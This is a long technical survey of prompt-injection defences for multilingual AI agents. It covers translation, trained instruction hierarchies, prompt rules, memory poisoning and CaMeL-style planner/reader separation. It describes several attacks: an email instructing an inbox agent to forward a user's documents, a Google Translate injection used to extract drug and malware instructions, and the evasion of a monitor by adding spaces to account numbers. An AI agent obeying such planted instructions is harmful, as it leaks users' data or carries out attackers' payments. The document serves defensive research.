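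In languages with very little data, good translation can remove an accidental protection. Many attacks on GPT-4 in Hmong failed in 2023 because the model didn't understand them. If software had translated those requests into clear English, the model would have had to refuse them, as it nearly always did with harmful requests in English. Injected instructions are more of a worry, because agents resist them less reliably than chat models refuse openly harmful requests in English. Software that is bad at Hmong may instead turn a harmless email into nonsense.

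Translation can also fail on mixed-language text. The software usually needs to know the source language, so if a detector labels an email as English, a Korean sentence in it may go untranslated. A detector that relies on script can misidentify Hindi written in Latin letters. Splitting the email into sentences and identifying the language of each would help, but attackers can also switch languages within a sentence.

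Translation also adds cost and delay. To summarise twelve emails and six documents, the inbox assistant would need eighteen translations before it could start writing, and perhaps another to turn the summary back into Hindi. Classifying text takes much less computation than rewriting it. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model takes about 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre chip and can check the parts of a longer document in parallel.

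One compromise is to translate a copy of each email for the filter and give the agent the original. The agent then sees names and figures exactly as the sender wrote them, but it loses the benefit Hofman and colleagues measured, which came from the agent reading English. An attacker could also look for wording that seems harmless in translation but still works on the agent in the original language.

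### Attacks on the translator

Many translation services now use language models, so an attacker may be able to inject instructions into the translator. This happened to Google Translate in early 2026, a few months after Google moved the service to its Gemini models. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* describes how a user typed a question in Chinese and added an instruction in English underneath. The service answered the question instead of translating it. A well-known jailbreaker then used the same method to get instructions for making drugs and malware.

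In these cases, users attacked a service they were using themselves. With an agent, the instruction to the translator could arrive in a stranger's email. For example, an email in Hindi could include a line telling the translator to output a different message. If the translator complied, the agent and any English filter would receive only the attacker's chosen text. No one in the Google Translate case tried this on an agent, but the same weakness makes agents vulnerable.

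An operator can reduce this risk by using an older kind of translation model that was trained only to translate, not to follow instructions. M2M100 is one example, but its translations made attacks succeed more often in the tests by Alanova and colleagues. Another option is to give the translator no tools and check its output with a filter. The damage from a hijacked translator would then depend on whether the filter and the agent recognise the attacker's English text as an attack, which is the same problem as with an ordinary English injection.

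### Repeated random translation

One proposed defence uses translation to disrupt attacks in any language, including English. In ÞÝÐING (Icelandic for "translation"), Helgason and colleagues propose sending untrusted text through three to six translations in a row. The text might go from English to Mongolian, Finnish, Arabic and back to English. Software would choose the languages at random each time from a pool of at least 15. Each translation is supposed to preserve the meaning while destroying the exact wording that an attack depends on. The translation models would also have instructions to describe any code in words instead of reproducing it.

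The proposal offers a theoretical argument and a plan for experiments but no results, so there is no evidence yet on how many attacks the defence stops or how much it damages ordinary messages.

Its main argument for security is that attackers can't predict the route. Helgason and colleagues count more than 32,760 possible chains of four steps, and argue that this makes it computationally intractable to design an attack that survives them all. That figure is 15 × 14 × 13 × 12, the number of ways to pick four different languages in order from a pool of 15. But their own example has four translations and only three languages between the English versions, which would give 2,730 chains.

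Either number is small for a computer. More importantly, an attacker doesn't need to know which route is used if the attack survives most routes. The attacker could just try different wordings of an injection on a few hundred random chains and keep the one that survives best.

Plainly worded injections should survive translation, because a translation that preserves an email's meaning also preserves any instruction in it, such as one to forward documents to an outside address. Translation is a more promising defence against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, such as the optimised suffixes in some jailbreaks, because it would probably scramble the string.

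Repeated translation would also damage harmless text. If each translation had the 5.8% error rate that Hofman and colleagues measured, and errors were independent, only about 79% of texts would be free of errors after four translations and 70% after six. The error rate could be higher if the chain included a language with little training data. If the translators are language models, each step also gives the attacker another model to hijack.

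## Defences trained into the model or written in its instructions

When a filter misses an injection in Telugu, the agent itself has to resist it. Developers can train the agent to rank instructions by their source, and operators can add rules to its prompt. Both defences depend on how well the agent handles the language. In the few tests so far, they have mostly kept more of their effectiveness in other languages than filters have, but few of those tests used attacks written in a language with little training data.

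### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

The instruction hierarchy ranks system instructions above the user's request, and the request above anything a tool returns. Developers train models to apply it using examples in which two instructions conflict and the target answer follows the higher-ranked one. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI used this method for GPT-4o mini.

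StruQ, an earlier defence, handles the simpler case of one trusted instruction and one block of data, with markers between them. Its developers take an ordinary example, such as a request to summarise an article, and insert a second instruction into the article. The target answer y is still the summary. Training then lowers

loss = −log p(y | x)

where x is the whole prompt, including the inserted instruction.

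Chen and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap, because the model is trained on good answers but never on bad ones. Their method, SecAlign, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, and trains the model to prefer the answer that follows the user's instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction. Nobody has to label the pairs by hand, because the position of each instruction determines which answer is right.

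SecAlign's training used only two simple kinds of injection, but it cut the success rate of all the hand-written attacks in its tests to 0%. Computer-optimised attacks against the model mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time with SecAlign, but one of them succeeded more than half the time with StruQ. These results depend heavily on the test. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested StruQ on Llama 3 8B and found attack success rates from 3% to 100%.

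Chen and colleagues also ran one small test outside English, translating part of a simple injected command into Chinese or Spanish. The attack never succeeded against StruQ or SecAlign on Llama 3 8B. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one easy command in two languages with plenty of training data. There seems to be no published test that compares models with and without either defence across a wider range of languages.

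Researchers usually train these defences in English. For the protection to work in Hindi, the model must have learned to ignore commands based on where they appear. It must also give the user's request as much weight in Hindi as in English. Otherwise, it could follow an injection that is no more persuasive than usual.

### Conflicts between instructions in six languages

*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tests both requirements with a benchmark, XIH-Bench, that gives a model two conflicting instructions of different rank and varies the language of each separately. It covers English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese in every combination, with 13 models and 78,894 test cases. Three of the four kinds of conflict concern the format of the answer, whether to translate a passage or answer a question about it, and which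 persona to adopt. In the fourth, the only one that resembles an attack, the lower-ranked instruction is an attempt to gain access without the right code.

The score compares performance with and without the conflicting instruction:

compliance = score with the conflict / score without it

At 100%, the lower-ranked instruction has no effect. Because the result is divided by the score without the conflict, a model's general weakness in a language doesn't count as a failure to rank instructions.

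The most relevant results for the inbox assistant are those in which a tool's output contradicts the user. These are averages over all 13 models:

| User's language | Compliance, tool text in the same language | Compliance, tool text in English | Compliance, average of the five other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 54.6% | 54.6% | 61.5% |
| German | 59.1% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| Hindi | 55.9% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
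| Chinese | 52.5% | 57.1% | 59.7% |
| Spanish | 54.7% | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| French | 57.4% | 57.7% | 60.9% |

In all six languages, the models were worst at ignoring an instruction when it was in the user's own language. The effect was about 6 points for conflicts between user and tool, but under 2 points when the higher-ranked instruction came from the operator. Moon and colleagues think a change of language helps a model tell the two sources of instructions apart. This would fit the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which models identified the speaker partly by style.

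An attacker would therefore do best to write in the victim's language, as in the invented mailbox example. When the tool's instruction is in Hindi, compliance is 64.8% with an English user and 55.9% with a Hindi user.

English instructions were also unusually hard to override. Moon and colleagues show results for six models in detail. GPT-5 scored above 95% in every language. For four of the other five, lower-ranked instructions were hardest to override in English, and for three they were easiest to override in Hindi. Models also often complied most with the higher-ranked instruction when it was in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance was 71% with that instruction in English and 56% to 60% in the other languages. But Qwen3-30B did best with Chinese, and Mistral-Small with German.

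These results may help explain why GPT-5-mini followed more injections in Hindi and Chinese than in English in the MAPS security test. In XIH-Bench, however, it overrode lower-ranked instructions slightly more easily when they were in Hindi or Chinese than in English. It followed higher-ranked instructions 92% of the time when they were in English, but about 84% to 85% of the time when they were in Hindi or Chinese. If Hofman and colleagues translated the user's task along with the attack, the MAPS increase could therefore have come from the model following the user's request less reliably.

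XIH-Bench tests models as released, so it doesn't measure how much of their compliance comes from hierarchy training. It also leaves out low-resource languages. GPT-5's scores varied by only 1 to 2 points between languages, which suggests that strong models can rank instructions almost equally well in all six languages.

### A defence trained in Portuguese

A Brazilian study measured the effect of a trained defence in languages missing from its training, which the SecAlign check could not do. Fuziwara Filho, de Aguiar and Traina, in *A Cross-Lingual Security Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Small Language Models*, used a method called DefensiveTokens, which leaves the model unchanged and adds a few "soft tokens" to the start of the prompt. These are lists of numbers in the form the model uses for words, but they don't correspond to real words. Training adjusts the numbers to make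 the model ignore injections, and an operator can leave the tokens out when there is no untrusted text.

The three researchers trained five soft tokens for each of three small models on 45,000 questions from Brazilian patients, half of them with a Portuguese injection added. They then tested 4,375 other questions with injections in Portuguese and machine translations into four languages. The system instructions and the patient's question stayed in Portuguese, so only the injection language varied. Each injection told the model to print a particular word. The table shows attack success without and with the soft tokens, and the share of successful attacks removed:

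| Injection language | Llama 3.2 3B | Removed | Qwen 2.5 7B | Removed | Phi-4 Mini | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portuguese | 18.4% → 3.9% | 79% | 99.6% → 3.5% | 96% | 53.6% → 18.5% | 65% |
| Spanish | 4.5% → 0.5% | 90% | 44.3% → 0.2% | 99% | 61.1% → 26.0% | 58% |
| French | 5.7% → 3.3% | 41% | 48.2% → 3.4% | 93% | 47.3% → 16.3% | 65% |
| English | 9.9% → 1.2% | 87% | 99.2% → 1.7% | 98% | 67.0% → 15.4% | 77% |
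| German | 1.2% → 0.1% | 92% | 47.1% → 0.4% | 99% | 44.7% → 18.4% | 59% |

The transfer gap relative to Portuguese, the training language, was 8 percentage points or less for every model and language except Llama in French, and it was often negative. The choice of model mattered more than the language, since Phi-4 Mini still followed 15% to 26% of injections with the defence on.

The French result on Llama is probably a scoring error. The researchers counted a French attack as successful if the answer contained "pirat", from the French word for "hacked". But the answers are medical advice in Portuguese, and "respiratória", the Portuguese word for "respiratory", also contains "pirat". This would explain why the French rate stays at 3.3% to 3.4% on both Llama and Qwen while the rates in the other three new languages fall below 2%.

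Without the defence, Portuguese and English injections succeeded most often on Llama and Qwen. This matches XIH-Bench, where models found it hard to ignore instructions in the user's language and in English.

The study is stronger evidence of transfer than anything available for StruQ or SecAlign, but the test was fairly easy. All five languages are European and use Latin letters, and Spanish is very close to Portuguese. Soft tokens trained on Portuguese might be much less effective against an injection in Amharic. Training and testing used the same seven types of attack, and no attacker adapted to the defence. Fuziwara Filho and colleagues also don't report whether the models' answers to patients got worse.

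### Protective instructions and poisoned memory

Operators can't usually retrain a commercial model, but they can write rules into its prompt. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on assistants that remember facts about users between conversations. In the attack, a document contains an instruction to save a false memory, for example that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address. The assistant may then act on that memory weeks later, when the document is gone.

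For the language test, Pulipaka and colleagues used 200 documents, ten in each of 20 languages ranging from Spanish and Chinese to Amharic, Igbo and Kirundi. They describe the documents as translated, but nearly all are BBC articles from a multilingual news collection. The test varies the language of the text around the injection, but the injection itself is always in English.

They compared a simple instruction, which tells the assistant not to form memories from outside content, with one that an automated method had rewritten repeatedly to withstand attacks. They also ran a stronger attack, which another automated search had adapted to the defended prompt. The table shows how often the assistant saved the false memory, with the results for English documents in brackets:

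| Model | No defence | Simple | Optimised | Simple, adapted attack | Optimised, adapted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% (99.4%) | 98% (96.8%) | 0% (0%) | 94% (93.2%) | 4% (2.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% (99.8%) | 94% (94.6%) | 0% (1.2%) | 86.5% (90.4%) | 4.5% (15.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% (64.2%) | 16.5% (21%) | 0% (0%) | 1.5% (6.6%) | 0% (0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% (88.6%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
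| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.5% (95%) | 77% (86.6%) | 7.5% (6.2%) | 96% (98.8%) | 55.5% (64.6%) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 95.5% (96.2%) | 94% (89.4%) | 0% (0.4%) | 96.5% (96.6%) | 17% (25.2%) |

(The English figures are for false memories about preferences and behaviour. The paper has a second English set, about actions with tools, but Claude saved only 6.5% of those without a defence, so the multilingual set seems to resemble the first.)

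The results depended heavily on the wording of the instruction and on the model, but very little on the language of the document. The simple instruction stopped every attack on Gemini and almost none on GPT-5.4. The optimised instruction worked well until the attacker adapted to it. Adapted attacks on Kimi-K2.6 then succeeded 55.5% of the time in non-English documents and 64.6% of the time in English ones, so the failure was not specific to other languages.

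Pulipaka and colleagues also tested the simple instruction combined with marks around the untrusted document, and here GPT-5.4 was a clear exception. The adapted attack succeeded against it 26.4% of the time with English documents and 49.5% of the time with documents in other languages. On the other five models, the two rates differed by no more than about 2 percentage points.

An English command in an Amharic article may have worked so well because it matched the language of the user's request, which seems to have been in English. XIH-Bench found that a change of language helps models separate sources, but here the change separated the attack from the article rather than from the request. The attack also imitates the end of the document and is worded as a note from the user, so the switch to English may even have made it look more authentic. An Amharic injection could give quite different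 results. The paper gives no figures for individual languages, and ten documents in each would be too few to compare them.

### A safety instruction against harmful requests

The best evidence that a written rule can work against attacks in other languages comes from STING, where the attacker is the user. *Helpful to a Fault* added a short English instruction to the agent's prompt. It tells the agent to help with valid goals but to refuse if the request or the conversation so far clearly reveals a harmful plan, "regardless of language". The table shows how much this reduced the AgentHarm score on harmful tasks:

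| | English | Chinese | French | Ukrainian | Hindi | Urdu | Telugu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Next | 38.9% | 38.2% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 40.5% | 38.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 13.8% | | | 16.8% | | | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | | | 44.1% | | | 47.4% |

On Qwen3-Next, the transfer gap was at most 6 percentage points, within the margins of error (around 7 points either way for each language). On the other two models, the instruction worked better in Ukrainian and Telugu than in English. But most of the harm remained. In English, Qwen3-Next's harm score fell from about 68% to about 41%. The instruction also lowered Qwen3-Next's scores on harmless tasks by nearly 6% in every language.

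The two filters tested against the same attacks were much less effective, and OpenAI's moderation service lost most of its effect in Telugu. One likely reason is that a filter relies on its own language skills, so a small filter may not understand a Telugu request that the agent does. With a written rule, the same model interprets the request and applies the rule. If that model's Telugu is too poor to recognise a harmful plan, it may also be too poor to carry the plan out. The rule may also strengthen a refusal mechanism that already works across languages, as the experiments on the refusal direction suggest.

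The instruction also requires the agent to consider the whole conversation, which helps against an attacker whose individual messages look innocent. This probably explains much of the instruction's advantage in English, so language accounts for only part of the difference between the defences.

Written rules don't always carry over as well to other languages. The self-verification prompt that Atil and colleagues tested was much less effective in Bengali than in English against one jailbreak of GPT-4o. A rule against following instructions in emails only works if the agent can tell which text came from an email.

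Operators who localise their products must also decide whether to translate the rule. *Imperative Interference* (2026) tested translated system instructions, though not under attack, and found that the effect depended on the combination of model, language and instruction. Claude Haiku always followed one restriction in English and never in Mandarin, while Gemini did the opposite. In another case, Haiku's compliance rose from 50% to 100% with a Mandarin translation that had put a word in bold. Operators who have already tested a rule in English can avoid these surprises by leaving it in English, but they need to test any translation separately.

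### Developers' published results

Developers report injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a rate of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test.

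These are overall rates, so they could hide a much higher rate in one language, and all the attacks may have been in English.

Much of an agent's protection can also come from safeguards added to the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the browser agent of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. If those safeguards work less well in some language, the success rate in that language could be much closer to 31.5%. VentureBeat also notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers injections only in a test of known attacks on connectors.

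To be useful here, a system card would need to report prompt injection results by language, with the safeguards on and off. Refusal rates by language don't measure resistance to these attacks.

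## Limits on what the agent may do

Limits on tools, unlike filters, training and written rules, can work even when an injection fools the model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that recent work has converged on this approach, in which software outside the model checks the agent's actions against fixed rules.

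The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. If the inbox assistant only has to summarise mail, the operator can leave out the tool that sends it. An instruction to forward documents then fails in every language, because the agent cannot carry it out. Users can set such limits too. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) mentions MiniScope, a system that restricts agents to permissions the user has authorised.

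Least privilege helps much less once the user also wants the agent to send email. As Tallam and Miller (2025) note in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, an agent with permission to send email can still leak private data in a message that looks ordinary. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a stricter principle, that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tries to achieve this by making the agent plan before it reads untrusted text.

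### CaMeL on the inbox example

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. A planner can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a reader that has no tools. CaMeL adds software that runs the plan and checks each tool call.

Suppose a user asks in Hindi for a summary of this morning's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward her documents.

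1. The planner receives her request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program:

```
messages = list_messages(date="today")
emails = [open_message(m) for m in messages]
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these in Hindi", emails)
show_user(summary)
```

2. The software runs the program and stores the emails in a variable. The planner doesn't see what the variable contains.
3. The software passes the emails to the reader. The stranger's instruction might fool the reader, but the reader can only return text.
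4. The software shows the user the summary. No line of the program sends mail, so the documents stay where they are.

Now suppose she asks the assistant to send Meera the document that Meera requested this morning. This plan must include the mail tool, and the reader must find Meera's address in the emails. An injection could make the reader return the stranger's address instead. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges that his original design had this flaw.

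CaMeL deals with it by labelling every value with its source. Anything computed from that value inherits the label. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted. Before calling the mail tool, the software applies a rule, such as allowing mail only to known contacts. If the address isn't among them, the software can ask the user to approve the message.

### Why the language of the attack shouldn't matter

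The argument that these limits hold in any language has five premises:

1. The planner reads only the user's request and other trusted text, so an injection can't change the plan.
2. The software calls only the tools in the plan.
3. The reader can't call tools, whatever it reads.
4. The software tracks the source of each piece of data correctly.
5. The rules depend on those sources and on the tool's arguments, such as an address, and ignore the wording of the email.

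If all five are true, translating the injection into Telugu does not affect anything the defence relies on, because no part of the system has to recognise the attack. The stranger's attempt to add a forwarding step should fail even in untested languages, an assurance that no filter or trained defence can offer.

Some measurements suggest that such defences don't depend on wording. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues hid instructions in images that a tool later decoded. Their software labelled all decoded text as untrusted and blocked it from triggering critical actions. No attack succeeded against this software, while 62.5% succeeded against a keyword scanner. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also reports that its blocking depended on where data came from, not on how the attacker phrased the injection.

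The argument covers only the language of the injection, though. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if a user asks for something harmful in Telugu, the planner will write a plan for it unless it refuses. CaMeL therefore adds no protection against misuse requests or jailbreaks.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that a plan based only on trusted information determines which tools the agent can call and in what order. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the plan the agent takes. If the plan is to pay an invoice only when it is overdue, an email can make the invoice look overdue, but it can't add a second payment to the plan. The rules also guarantee that no tool call goes ahead with data they forbid.

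Even with both guarantees, the reader's summary could contain a false claim or pass the stranger's instruction on to the user, who might then follow it. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL doesn't check the text it shows to users.

The guarantees also give little protection when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document. In one test in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the user asks the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file whose contents an attacker has replaced. Tracking sources can't distinguish the real instructions from the false ones, because both come from the same file. The only way to block the attack is to forbid payments based on files, which also makes the user's task impossible.

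Operators can also write bad rules. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's rules apply to one tool call at a time, and *SoK* (2026) warns that several permitted steps can be harmful in combination.

The software can have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL sometimes loses track of a value's source. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made CaMeL treat the result as trusted. This would break the fourth premise in every language.

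A partial copy of CaMeL may not help at all. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a version that kept the idea of fixed rules for commands but left out the separate reader and the software that runs the plan. This version produced no clear reduction in attacks across five models. The result is weak evidence about the full design, because the second and third premises no longer applied.

### Where language comes back in

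Even if the language of the injection no longer matters, the language of the request and the emails can still cause problems in at least four places. These problems are inferred, since nobody seems to have measured them on CaMeL.

The planner may misread the request. The Hindi word *kal* can mean yesterday or tomorrow, depending on context, so a planner that misreads it will fetch the wrong day's emails. An ordinary agent might detect the mistake when it opens the emails, but CaMeL's planner has no access to them. MAPS found signs of planning errors in ordinary agents working in languages other than English, and such errors are more serious when the agent can't revise its plan. A misreading could also add a call to the mail tool that the user didn't want, and an attacker could benefit from this error despite being unable to cause it.

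The reader is an ordinary language model, so it may extract false content, and an injection in Telugu might fool it more often than one in English. If it reports the wrong amount for a bill, a rule about who may receive money won't catch the error. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's suggestion that a smaller, cheaper model could do the reading, because extracting information is easier than planning. That may work in English, but small models tend to be much worse at languages with little training data. Limiting the reader's answer to a number or a date would restrict what an attacker could insert, although the answer could still be wrong.

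Rules may have to compare names written in different scripts. Suppose the user's contacts list Meera as मीरा, while her email is signed "Mira". A rule that requires an exact match would block a legitimate message. A looser rule might accept a stranger who has chosen a similar name. Comparing email addresses or account numbers avoids most of these errors, but the same account number can still appear in two forms because Hindi and Arabic have their own digits.

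A user may have to approve text that she can't read. An English-speaking manager who has to approve a reply in Korean could ask the agent for a translation, but it might come from a model that has just read the attacker's email. It would be safer for the software to show her the exact address, file name and amount in a fixed English format. She could check those without knowing Korean, though she still couldn't judge the message itself.

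User approval is a weak safeguard even in a familiar language. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) warns that too many approval requests cause fatigue, and Tallam and Miller describe users who approve warnings without reading them. If name comparisons fail more often across scripts, Hindi users would receive more approval requests than English users for the same work, and would be more likely to stop reading them.

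### Security and lost tasks

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) reports that CaMeL reduces the share of tasks completed from 84% to 77%, but Tallam and Miller put the share with CaMeL at 67%. The 77% and 67% figures may come from different versions of the CaMeL paper.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the rules on and off. The fixed plan and the separate reader were in place both times:

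| | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, rules off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5, rules off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2, rules on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, rules on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The fixed plan provided most of the protection. In two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the user's task would never involve. Turning on the rules stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. There were only 16 different tasks, so the completion rates are imprecise.

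In two of the attacks that succeeded without rules, the plan undid its own protection. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely, and the planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained. An injection in the file could then trigger any of several tools.

Strict rules don't have to reduce task completion this much. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose plans can mark specific pieces of untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use. With GPT-5.2 and its rules always on, Randori completed 75% of the tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both through the file with false payment instructions.

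### When agents pass work to each other

Many products divide work between several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in this setup even if every agent uses CaMeL. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains an injection. A coordinating agent puts the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's planner treats that request as coming from its user, so it reads the injection as a trusted instruction and also emails the data to an outside address.

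Their solution, Multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so such data has to travel as variables, which the next planner can't read. To test it, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. They switched off CaMeL's rules about data, so the results reflect only the fixed plans and the separation between instructions and data:

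| | Attack success: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
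| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

No attack succeeded against Multi-CaMeL, but on average the agents completed only about half as many tasks as they did without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the further drop in completed tasks from ordinary CaMeL to Multi-CaMeL as modest, which is fair for Claude Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed over a third fewer tasks. On a second test set, about managing industrial equipment, average task completion fell less, from 79.5% without CaMeL to 57.9% with CaMeL in each agent and 54.7% with Multi-CaMeL.

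With limits on what the agent could do, GPT-5.5 completed about a quarter fewer tasks. There was no measured gain in security, because no attack had succeeded against it without the limits. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might still have worked.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. The strongest models generally lost fewer tasks, presumably because their plans allowed for more of what the data might contain. This suggests that the number of tasks lost under CaMeL could depend on language even if its security doesn't. If a model plans less well from a Hindi request than from an English one, it may lose more tasks in Hindi, as a weaker model does in English.

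### Tests outside English

There seems to be no published test of CaMeL, Multi-CaMeL or a similar design in any language other than English. The claim that their protection carries over to other languages therefore rests on the argument from the five premises, and nobody has measured how many tasks they stop the agent from completing in those languages.

The closest evidence comes from Rassul and Rashid's AgentShield, which checks an agent's tool calls and ignores the wording of what it reads. It raises an alarm if the agent sends money or mail to a destination that isn't on an approved list, uses a planted password, or calls a decoy tool that no honest task would need. Rassul and Rashid attacked four models on AgentDojo in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. These are the shares of attacks that raised an alarm:

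| | English | Kurdish | Arabic | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 34.4% | 39.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.2% | 39.1% | 35.9% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 24.3% | 25.8% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.6% | 24.7% | 25.8% | 26.2% |

The lower rates outside English don't necessarily mean that AgentShield worked less well there. These rates include attacks that the model ignored, which left AgentShield nothing to detect, so GPT-4o-mini may have followed fewer injected instructions in Kurdish. Among attacks that succeeded, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini, but these counts combine the languages. Two ordinary text classifiers did far worse in the same study, flagging nearly all Kurdish and Arabic text, harmless or not.

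AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 runs of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, but those tasks are in English. A Kurdish user whose contacts appear in two scripts would be a harder test for the approved list.

Attacks designed to evade AgentShield got past it seven times, all on the two open models. In five of those cases, Llama had added spaces to a bank account number, and the software no longer recognised it. This is odd, because a list of approved accounts should reject any number not on it, so extra spaces should cause false alarms rather than missed attacks. The check may have worked differently from its description. Either way, the failure came from how the model wrote the number, and digits in another script could cause the same problem unless the software first converts them to a standard form.
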